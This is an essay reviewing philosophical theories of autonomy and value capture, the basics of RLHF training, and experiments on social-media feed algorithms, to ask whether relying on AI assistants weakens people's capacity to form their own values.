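# Does relying on AI assistants weaken people's capacity to form their own values?

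## What it means to form one's own values, and four ways this could go wrong

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that converse in ordinary language and carry out tasks on request. By the start of 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Many people ask for practical help, such as a summary or a piece of code, but they also ask whether they treated a friend badly, whether to stay in a marriage, or what kind of work would be worth doing. An answer to such a question contains a judgment about what matters, and anyone who acts on the answer adopts that judgment, at least on that occasion. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether making a habit of this could weaken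 people's capacity to form their own values. The *International AI Safety Report* lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, alongside its effects on the labour market.

Much of the disagreement is about what a value is and what makes it a person's own, and both questions are much older than AI assistants.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

A bookkeeper's father can no longer live alone. She can keep her job and pay a carer, or give up the job and move in with him. If she would rather keep the job, that ranking is a preference, and it shows in what she chooses. She also has attitudes, such as a dislike of care homes or the view that the state should pay relatives who stop working to provide care. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. Her values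 are the broader standards behind her preferences and attitudes, such as loyalty to family or independence, which she would also apply in quite different situations.

People seldom notice their values at work. In *Understanding values*, a summary of his widely used theory of ten basic values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz writes that values enter awareness when a decision sets one cherished value against another. The bookkeeper may have valued both loyalty and independence for thirty years without having to weigh them. Her father's illness makes her weigh them, and this is also when she is likely to look for advice. In Schwartz's theory, each person's values are ordered by importance, and a change in values is usually a change in their relative weight. If the bookkeeper's values changed in this way, she might still care about independence, but less than she did compared with something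 else.

The distinction between preferences, attitudes and values matters when interpreting experiments. A rise in the price of carers could reverse the bookkeeper's preference without changing anything else about her. A documentary could change her attitude to care homes. A change in a value would have to show up in many places, including how she votes, whom she admires and what she does about her father. Most experiments with AI assistants measure attitudes, often on one issue, and a change in those does not establish a change in values. Attitudes and values are connected, though. Hanel and colleagues describe an experiment in which, surprisingly, attacking the value of equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action directly. One explanation is that people rarely question their values, and so have few arguments ready to defend them.

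Preferences are also a poor guide to the values behind them. One bookkeeper keeps her job because she loves it and another because she needs the wage, but their choices look the same. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on how AI systems might represent what people care about, therefore discusses an approach that treats values as criteria connecting people's choices to what they want to uphold, honour or cherish. It warns that assistants may misread what people value, or recognize a value correctly but apply it in the wrong context.

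### What makes a value one's own

Autonomy means governing oneself by values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions philosophers have proposed for it into competency conditions, which concern the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the values are really the person's. Suppose the bookkeeper talks her problem over with an assistant for several evenings. It advises her to keep the job because she has carried the family long enough. She does so, and comes to believe that a person's first duty is to her own life. Nobody doubts that she can reason, so the question is whether that belief is authentically hers.

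People have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to want it. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, people govern themselves when the desire that moves them is one they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on a strict version of this view, an addict with no objection to the addiction is autonomous and an addict who would rather resist is not, even if neither could resist the craving. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes Gerald Dworkin's related definition of autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. By these standards, the bookkeeper's belief is hers if she can reflect critically on it and still endorse it, even though an assistant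 put it into words first.

But the standpoint from which a person reflects on a belief may come from the same source as the belief. Marilyn Friedman's example is a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Endorsement theories imply that she would be more autonomous if she acted on her disapproval, but Friedman thought she might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance. We could require the wife to examine her disapproval too, but that examination would need another to justify it, and so on without end. A user who asks an assistant whether its earlier advice was sound adds a level of reflection that has the same problem.

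John Christman looks instead at how a person came to have a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he holds that a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. He later put the test in terms of alienation, asking whether she would reject the desire or recoil from it if she reflected on how she came by it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* that this reflection must last over time, take place in a range of conditions and be free from distortion. The bookkeeper, for example, might reread all those evenings of conversation. If she finds that the assistant raised considerations she had missed, and is glad of it, then for Christman the belief is hers. If she finds that it agreed with whatever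 she had typed last, and feels cheated, then the belief is not hers.

Paul Benson objects that this test fails when an influence is deepest. He describes a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. If she were shown how she came to believe this, she might well not object, because the belief itself shapes her reaction. Someone who had talked things over with an AI assistant since childhood could be in a similar position.

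Values can also change in troubling ways without anyone influencing them. Jon Elster's well-known example is the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Without noticing, the fox has adjusted its tastes to what it can get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Rubel and colleagues give the workplace example of an employee who is repeatedly passed over for promotion and comes to think that management jobs are unattractive anyway. Elster wanted to distinguish such cases from what he called character planning, in which people knowingly reshape their aims to fit their circumstances, but he had trouble saying what the difference was. It cannot be only that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, because many harmless preferences, such as hunger, do too.

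Colburn proposes that autonomy consists in "deciding for oneself what is valuable" and living accordingly, and that covert influence defeats it. Colburn calls an influence covert if it could explain a person's commitment only by staying hidden from her. For example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. Once people know what happened, they either find another reason to want it or disown the craving. Likewise, the fox cannot believe that the grapes are sour while seeing that it believes this only because they hang too high. An assistant could help the bookkeeper respond to her situation in either of two ways. She is doing character planning if she acknowledges that she cannot afford a carer and sets about finding worth in the life that is open to her. If she instead decides that bookkeeping was never worth doing, and would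 drop the thought on seeing where it came from, she has done what the fox did.

By this test, it is fairly clear that an assistant influences the bookkeeper openly when it offers reasons and she weighs and accepts them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which users treat an assistant's output as neutral information and unknowingly adopt the values in it. The fact that they don't know doesn't by itself make the influence covert as Colburn defines it. That depends on whether they would still hold those values after finding out, which researchers could check by telling people and seeing which values they keep.

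Relational accounts of autonomy, developed by feminist philosophers, question the idea of a person choosing alone, which these tests seem to assume. Jennifer Nedelsky stated their main point in 1989, that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and others enable people to be autonomous, rather than isolation. Some of these accounts treat relationships as causes of autonomy. Diana Meyers understands autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, which upbringing can strengthen or damage. Meyers also thinks a person can be able to decide in particular situations without being able to decide large questions, such as whether to have children or pursue a career. On this view, the origin of the bookkeeper's one belief matters less than how those evenings affected her skill at working such things out.

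Marina Oshana goes further and treats social conditions as part of autonomy itself. As Rubel and colleagues explain, Oshana holds that people lack autonomy if others could choose to take control of their lives, even if nobody does. On this account, the bookkeeper could endorse her belief and be content with how she came to hold it, yet still lack autonomy if she had nobody else to turn to and the company behind the assistant could steer her by altering the assistant.

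Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is the closest example in this literature to someone who delegates everything. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than her husband's. She seems untroubled by this, so she appears to pass Frankfurt's test. Andrea Westlund thinks that people can be authentically committed even to norms that subordinate them, provided they are answerable to others for the commitment. This suggests asking whether someone who has adopted an assistant's view can defend it to a sister who disagrees, without going back to the assistant for the reply. Uma Narayan's standard is much lower. She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person was seriously impaired or outright coerced, and nearly all users of assistants would meet that standard. History and skill look more useful than endorsement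 for judging a long habit, as opposed to a single piece of advice, because a thoroughly successful influence would produce endorsement anyway.

### Why influence alone is no loss

None of these accounts requires people to create their values from nothing. Joel Feinberg observed that no one selects their country, language or traditions, and the bookkeeper's loyalty to her family very likely came from the family itself. Colburn calls the idea that independence means freedom from all influence a straw man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy notes that everyone acts under influences they did not choose. Theories of autonomy try to explain why some of these influences undermine self-government while others merely contribute to it. Friends and novels also persuade people, and it would be odd to hold assistants to a stricter standard.

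The effects of delegation therefore have to be judged against an alternative. *The social consequences of AI delegation* asks for whom, and relative to what baseline, delegation makes things better or worse. It also lists benefits: advice can improve poor decisions, reach people who cannot afford a professional, and bring up options they would not have considered. Without an assistant, the bookkeeper may realistically end up relying on a brother who wants the house, rather than spending a month in undisturbed reflection.

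An assistant does differ from a brother in how its advice comes about. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which yields a fluent program with no particular tendency to be helpful. People then read pairs of answers to the same request and mark which one they prefer. The company uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead means about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Finally, the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring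 answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Companies vary the process, and many now use AI models to supply some of the ratings.

A rating of this kind shows that someone preferred one answer to another on one occasion, but not whether the answer served any standard the rater would stand by a year later. If the raters have picked up attitudes or values from assistants, their ratings will partly reflect those earlier assistants. *The social consequences of AI delegation* argues that a few developers could nudge the values of whole populations in the same direction, and that such influence has no clear precedent. The claim about precedent is debatable, since churches and state broadcasters have also reached whole populations, though not through private conversations about each person's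 own family.

### Four claims that can be true separately

The worry that assistants weaken people's capacity to form their own values runs together at least four claims:

1. Assistants shift people's values.
2. People delegate value judgments to assistants.
3. People's values become more alike.
4. People's ability to make value judgments unaided declines.

Each of these problems could occur without the others. Someone might leave every hard decision to an assistant that represented her values well, and her values might never change. Assistants that agreed with each user could change many people's values and make those values less alike. And a person could lose the ability to work through a dilemma even though her values stayed the same.

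A shift in values is probably the hardest of these to show. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to use an assistant or not, measured both their values and their attitudes, and repeated the measurements months later. Schwartz's theory offers a way to check the result. It arranges values in a circle, with concern for others opposite power and achievement. Hanel and colleagues cite experiments in which a change in one value moved its neighbours in the same direction and its opposites in the other. If using an assistant produced that pattern, the change would be hard to dismiss as a passing opinion. Researchers disagree about how far values can change. Some think they are too deeply embedded in a society to change on purpose, yet young Europeans came to put more weight on values such as security and tradition after the financial crisis of 2008. One kind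 of shift is value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for taking over a value from outside, usually a simplified one, without adapting it to one's own life.

Evidence of delegation has to come from what people ask and what they do next. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an assistant, lists several signs: users repeatedly ask what they should do and carry out the answer without examining it, treat the assistant's verdict on whether they are a good person as authoritative, or have it write messages to their partners with little input of their own. Conversation records show what users ask better than what they do, since a user may ignore the advice. A person can also approve each step and still delegate. *The social consequences of AI delegation* argues, about human oversight of machines generally, that a quick approval is not control if the person lacks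 the time, information or engagement to contest the result. Delegation is not necessarily a failure of autonomy, because deciding to follow someone's advice is itself a decision.

To show that values are becoming more alike, researchers would have to measure the spread of values across a population and find it shrinking faster among people who use assistants than among comparable people who don't. A shift in the average is not enough, since everyone could shift together and stay as far apart as before. Hanel and colleagues report that between 80 and 94% of people in more than 70 countries give similar importance to each of Schwartz's ten types of value, so values measured this abstractly have little room to converge. People vary more in what they take a value to mean. When participants in Brazil, India and the UK were asked to think of situations involving equality, their examples included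 equal pay, equal treatment of children and the end of racism, and it was rare for more than half the participants in a country to give the same one. A questionnaire about abstract values could therefore miss a convergence in these concrete meanings.

To test for a decline in ability, researchers can take people who have used an assistant for a while and compare their performance without it to that of a group that never had it. Researchers have looked for deskilling among doctors and programmers, where someone can check whether the diagnosis is right or the code runs. Value judgments can't be checked this way, so a study would have to measure something like Meyers's skills: whether people notice that two of their values conflict, can give reasons for a decision, and can revise it when the reasons fail. In an experiment described by Hanel and colleagues, participants who first read and rated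 reasons for and against the importance of equality held on to the value better when they then read an essay attacking it. A similar experiment could compare people who worked out their reasons alone with people who got theirs from an assistant.

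## Step counts and school rankings: the theory of value capture

The theory of value capture grew out of cases that involve numbers rather than conversation. C. Thi Nguyen, who coined the term, describes one in *Value Capture* (2024). A relative of his planned a long trip through Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they called off dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than the value of either, which no device measured.

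This anecdote is second-hand, and its account of what John and Shelley were thinking is a guess, but it contains every step of the theory. Capture begins with a person whose values are rich and subtle, or still taking shape. Fitness, for instance, can include the calm of paddling a canoe or the company of a team, and a person may never have put this into words. Next, something in the person's surroundings presents an explicit version of the value, typically one that is simplified, standardized or expressed as a number. A Fitbit, for example, displays a daily step total as a score. Finally, the person adopts the explicit version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. John and Shelley no longer have to work out what they want from exercise, or keep adjusting the answer as their lives change. Nguyen calls this outsourcing the process of value deliberation.

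His main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants read about each school's mission, visited, and talked to people. Some schools focused on legal research, others on corporate work or serving their local community, so choosing among them made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate the choice for most of them. Schools that kept to an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their original missions and worked on what the ranking formula rewards, chiefly the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

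The schools could have done all this without changing their values. In an interview with Good Authority, Espeland and Sauder explain that deans who detest the rankings attend to them because applicants, employers and trustees do. Some applicants also consider rank for practical reasons, because employers care where a lawyer trained. But Nguyen reports that most applicants seemed to care about rank directly, and he considers them a clear example of value capture.

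That is harder to establish than he suggests. An applicant who wants the highest-ranked law school that will admit her may have stopped asking what she wants from the law, or she may have made a sensible bet about jobs, and her forum posts could look the same either way. Another of his examples is less open to this doubt. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, issued it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, few people paid attention to the report, and governments became intensely concerned with their rank even though a higher one brought no concrete reward.

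### What does not count as capture

Nguyen's theory allows for rules of thumb, which people need. He imagines wanting to feel better in his body after too much time at a laptop. That is hard to act on during a busy day, so he aims for a step count instead. After a few months he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better, and then keeps, changes or drops the target. He doesn't count this as value capture because he still judges the step count by the richer value behind it. Similarly, someone who wants to work on immigration reform can pay attention to law school rankings, because a well-known school will give her influence, and still turn down the top school for one that teaches activism better.

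People can easily cross the boundary without noticing. Many have told Nguyen that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

Capture can also leave a person's stated values untouched. An academic may still sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each article by its citations and its journal's rank, and write more articles like the ones that scored well. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric determines how she applies her values but not how she describes them. He suspects that it is as common as the replacement of a value. A questionnaire about values could miss it. In WNYC Studios' *The Danger of Keeping Score*, he says that something like this happened to him, agreeing that his own career became a game.

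Getting a value from someone else is not value capture either. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and over the years he worked out what moved him in it. He thinks she would have been disappointed if his taste still matched hers exactly ten years later. So his theory is compatible with the view, common to most accounts of autonomy, that people get their values from others. He objects to adopting a value and leaving it unchanged.

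### Why crisp values win

Part of the explanation is psychological. People more readily accept a claim when it is easy to take in, for example because it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. Nguyen suggests that the same effect applies to numbers, since everyone is used to them. This is his own extension of the research on fonts and familiarity, but historians and sociologists have separately documented that people trust numbers more than they should.

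Crisp values are also easier to defend. An applicant will seldom have to explain choosing the higher-ranked of two schools, but if she chooses the lower-ranked one because she felt at home there, she will have to explain it to her parents and perhaps to employers. Crisp values are pleasant to live by, too, as board games show: players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it. *Playing Somebody Else's Game*, Henderson's review of Nguyen's later book *The Score*, quotes Nguyen's description of games as "an existential balm for the confusion of ordinary life". Adopting a metric as a goal brings some of that relief into work or health, but only by simplifying the goal.

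Nguyen thinks that keeping the relief but finding a better metric will rarely work, because metrics are crude for a reason. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor land, so it reflected what people most needed to know. But only locals could judge a hide, while a distant official could check an acre, which is the same size everywhere. Large institutions have to compare and add up information from people who share little background, so they prefer measures that leave out local detail, even though this makes those measures a poor fit as one person's values.

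### What a captured person loses

Nguyen considers three ways value capture might do harm. Taking part in shaping one's values might be good in itself; very explicit values might be too crude to express what people care about; and standardized values might fit particular people badly. He argues mainly for the last, using Elijah Millgram's account of how people learn what to value. They try out a goal, live with it for a while, and treat interest or boredom as evidence of how well it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the obvious goal of climbing harder and harder routes on the standard difficulty scale, and he was miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them as delicately as he could, and he came home from climbing trips restored and happy. Other climbers flourish on the difficulty scale, but a person who takes it as given doesn't find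 out whether it suits them.

This argument is about results. People who adjust their own values end up with ones that fit them better, because they know more about their own lives than any institution does. The argument doesn't depend on the idea that giving up control is a loss of autonomy. An earlier version of the paper did, but Nguyen found that the autonomy argument failed in light of feminist work on relational autonomy, and he remains undecided about whether a more careful version of that argument could succeed. His indecision matters a good deal when the advice comes from an assistant.

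### Consent, willpower and drink

Nguyen does not think capture is always a mistake. Metrics motivate people and help them understand one another, and some goals, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, need a precise target that millions of people share. He sees much less to gain from everyone pursuing the same version of fitness or family life. He proposes "value federalism", in which people share some values on a large scale and keep others local or personal.

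An obvious objection is that people choose value capture. They buy a Fitbit because they expect the numbers to get them walking, and the game designer Jane McGonigal defends such devices as a way to make dull tasks fun. If a score helps someone overcome a weak will, it seems to give her more control over her life. Nguyen replies that a badly fitting value does not fit any better because somebody chose it. He compares capture to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the user is responsible for agreeing but can only take or leave the whole package. His reply shows that consent does not remove the drawbacks of capture, but not that they outweigh the benefit of the extra walking, and Nguyen does not say that they always do.

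Ridge (2021) raised a sharper objection in *The Value of Value Capture*, a response to Nguyen's earlier work on games. Ridge argues that Nguyen moves too quickly from the claim that captured values are inaccurate to the claim that they make lives worse. Suppose that a woman with a history of binge drinking would ideally have an occasional glass of wine with friends. The risk that any one glass will lead to alcoholism is tiny, and the pleasure outweighs it. But the same reasoning applies at every dinner, and the risks add up. If, for illustration, each drink independently carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to alcoholism, the chance over n drinks would be 1 − 0.999^n, or about 63% after a thousand. She will do better if she believes that a drink is never worth the risk, even though that belief is false and cruder than the truth. An app that counts the minutes since her last drink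 and awards her a token at each milestone might help her by capturing her values.

Ridge admits that the details matter, since there is some evidence that people who believe one drink will ruin them go on to binge after a lapse. Nguyen's exclusion of proxies also answers part of the objection, because a drinker who adopts the rule knowing her own history, and reviews it from time to time, is still guided by her richer values. But Ridge's drinker has to believe the rule as well as follow it, because remembering that it is an exaggeration would weaken it just when she needs it. In such a case the captured value seems the better one to have.

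*The Score*, published in January 2026, contains a reply to the objection that most people should simply treat scores as rough guides. Henderson, in *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, quotes Nguyen's claim that metrics discourage reflective control, because their benefits depend on people accepting them as they are. A walker who decided to count swimming as steps might have a target that suited her better, but she could no longer compare totals with her friends. Nguyen told Kat Johnson in an interview for Audible that games are different, because players choose which scoring systems to play under and can change them. This explains why people are tempted to let a proxy replace their own values, but not how often they do so. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes the book on whether people can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

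### From scores to conversations

Johnson also asked Nguyen whether generative AI, which often gives people a single summarized answer, might lead them further astray, but Nguyen talked about likes and upvotes. *Full-Stack Alignment* does warn that AI assistants could cause "value collapse", in which users drift away from the many things they cared about towards thin objectives that are easy to optimize. For example, an assistant that served whatever wish a user expressed would reinforce momentary impulses that the user would later reject. The paper presents this as a risk and offers no evidence that it has happened.

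The paper cites Nguyen's work on gamification for the term "value collapse", but he uses it for something more specific. According to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's summary of his lecture on the subject, very clear values close people's minds. Values guide attention, so a person with a sharply defined goal stops looking at things outside it and has little chance of learning that they matter. If that is right, it helps explain why people whose values have been captured don't notice the problem and recover.

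The argument about coarse measurement does not apply easily to AI assistants. A Fitbit counts everyone's steps the same way, and the wearer cannot change how. The bookkeeper can tell an assistant that her father is proud and her brother unreliable, object to its first answer, and ask it to reconsider. Metrics are crude because strangers have to compare them and add them up, but nobody needs to add her conversation to anyone else's. Nguyen separates the problem of scale from the problem of outside origin. He describes, in slightly fictionalized form, humanities professors who set their own targets for defending their departments: 5% more posts, and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to push for creative work as well, but they had no way to track it across a university. Their targets were crude even though they had set them themselves. An assistant's advice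 could fit a person closely and still not be her own work.

Some coarseness may return through the training data. Nguyen's book, as the University of Utah describes it, explains how institutions limit what they record, and programs trained on those records are likely to inherit the gaps. A program that predicts student success by graduation rates will not measure whether students became more curious. This worry applies less directly to assistants, which have learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, in which people discuss curiosity at length. Companies use a numerical score to train assistants, but the user never sees it, so she cannot adopt it as a goal as John and Shelley adopted their step counts.

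Nguyen's concern about outsourcing deliberation applies better to AI assistants. Nguyen likens captured values to clothes bought off the rack, whereas an assistant can tailor its answers to the person. But values need adjusting over a person's life, and she is the first to notice the evidence for adjusting them, such as dread before a climbing trip or boredom at work. An assistant has only what she tells it. If she keeps noticing how things are going and rethinks her answer, the assistant may be no worse than the friend who taught Nguyen to love jazz, but if she takes each answer as given, she has outsourced her deliberation.

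It is less clear that she has been harmed. If the advice fits her well and the assistant revises it whenever she reports a problem, Nguyen's main argument, which is about bad fit, gives her no reason to stop. An objection to relying on a good assistant would have to rest on the claim he left undecided, that shaping one's own values is good in itself, or on the separate worry that people who stop shaping their values lose the ability to do so.

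An assistant's answer has only some of the attractions of a crisp value. It is easy to read, comes with reasons, and can end weeks of uncertainty. But it lacks the public standing of a ranking. The bookkeeper can't settle an argument with her brother by saying "the assistant advised it," though the reasons it gave her might persuade him. A recommendation about her father also doesn't give her a number to try to beat every morning.

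Application capture seems the most likely of Nguyen's forms of capture to occur with assistants. The bookkeeper might still sincerely say that she values loyalty to her family, while asking the assistant what loyalty requires each time her father's needs change. To detect this, researchers would have to give people like her a new case and see whether they can work out what loyalty requires without asking the assistant.

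## The X feed experiment: what a recommender changes and what it leaves alone

Social media feeds have shaped what people see for much longer than AI assistants have, and researchers have run randomized experiments on them with thousands of users. A feed's recommender is a program that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order, largely by predicting which ones the user will click on, like or share. It adapts to each user, as an assistant does.

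One of these experiments took place in the summer of 2023 on X, formerly Twitter. Users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some, and added others from accounts they did not follow. Because users could choose their own feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) were able to run the experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those who began, 4,965 completed the final survey, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

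Before the experiment, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both the effect of switching the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who came from the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off, among the other 3,759.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

The table gives each group's results at the end of the seven weeks, in per cent. The first row is the average share of a person's policy priorities that were issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are shares of people.

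| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

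Switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right by 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities, 5.5 on the Trump investigations and 7.4 on Zelensky (the table rounds these figures). On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

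Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that they had expected some influence on attitudes, but not such a clearly one-directional one.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Gauthier and colleagues combined the two in one measure, and the estimates for both switches were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. The shifts in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

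### Why the effect might last

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

People new to the algorithmic feed began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. Posts from accounts a person follows also appear in the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Anyone who then switched the algorithm off would have kept seeing the accounts they had followed, which could explain why long-standing users of the algorithm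 did not change their views when they left it.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment did not directly measure how long a new user's opinions would last. The difference in followed accounts also seems too small to explain the entire effect. Among people who stayed on the feed they already used, those on the algorithm were only about two percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, but nearly eight points more likely to lack a positive view of Zelensky. That comparison is rough, since the two groups had chosen their feeds, fewer than half the participants shared their account names, and a yes-or-no measure does not show how many such accounts people followed. Still, some participants may have made up their minds about Zelensky and had no reason to reconsider.

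The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups. Those on the chronological feed had rejected the default. They were slightly older, more often had a degree, and used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to resemble each other left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it. If so, it is notable that the algorithm shifted the views of people who had opted out of it.

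### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier and larger experiments had suggested that feed algorithms do not affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved people from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69% and cut uncivil posts by 43%. But it did not significantly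 change polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related experiments had similar results. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight attitude measures changed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, views of the candidates or turnout.

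All of these experiments took something away from people who were already using the platforms. If a feed influences people mostly early on, and they keep the accounts they followed and the opinions they formed, taking it away later may change little. The null results would then accurately measure the effect of switching an algorithm off, but would not show that the algorithm had never influenced anyone. The X experiment supports this interpretation because it found, on one platform in the same summer, no effect from switching the algorithm off, as on Facebook, and a clear effect from switching it on.

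Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether are also consistent with this. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, and deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, suggested other possible explanations, including that three months was too short or that people get too much of their information elsewhere. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Differences between the platforms may also matter, since political content made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds but around half of the posts recorded on X. To separate these explanations, someone would have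 to switch an algorithm on for new users of another platform. The two sets of results also partly agree, since neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment found an effect on affective polarization.

All these experiments changed some people's feeds while everyone else's stayed the same, so they could miss effects that spread across the whole network. Smitha Milli and colleagues note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that an algorithm could also shape attitudes indirectly, by encouraging people to write the kind of post it promotes. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a model fitted to Italian Twitter data to simulate moving everyone to a chronological feed. The audiences of different politicians and news outlets then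 overlapped more. The simulation covered who retweets whom and did not measure what anyone believes, but it shows how a feed could change the variety of views people meet without any individual-level experiment detecting it.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Affective polarization does respond when researchers target it directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. After three days with unchanged feeds, some participants had posts with at least four of these features pushed far down their feeds for a week, while others saw more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

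The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 points warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that a shift of this size equals about three years of change in American partisan hostility. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

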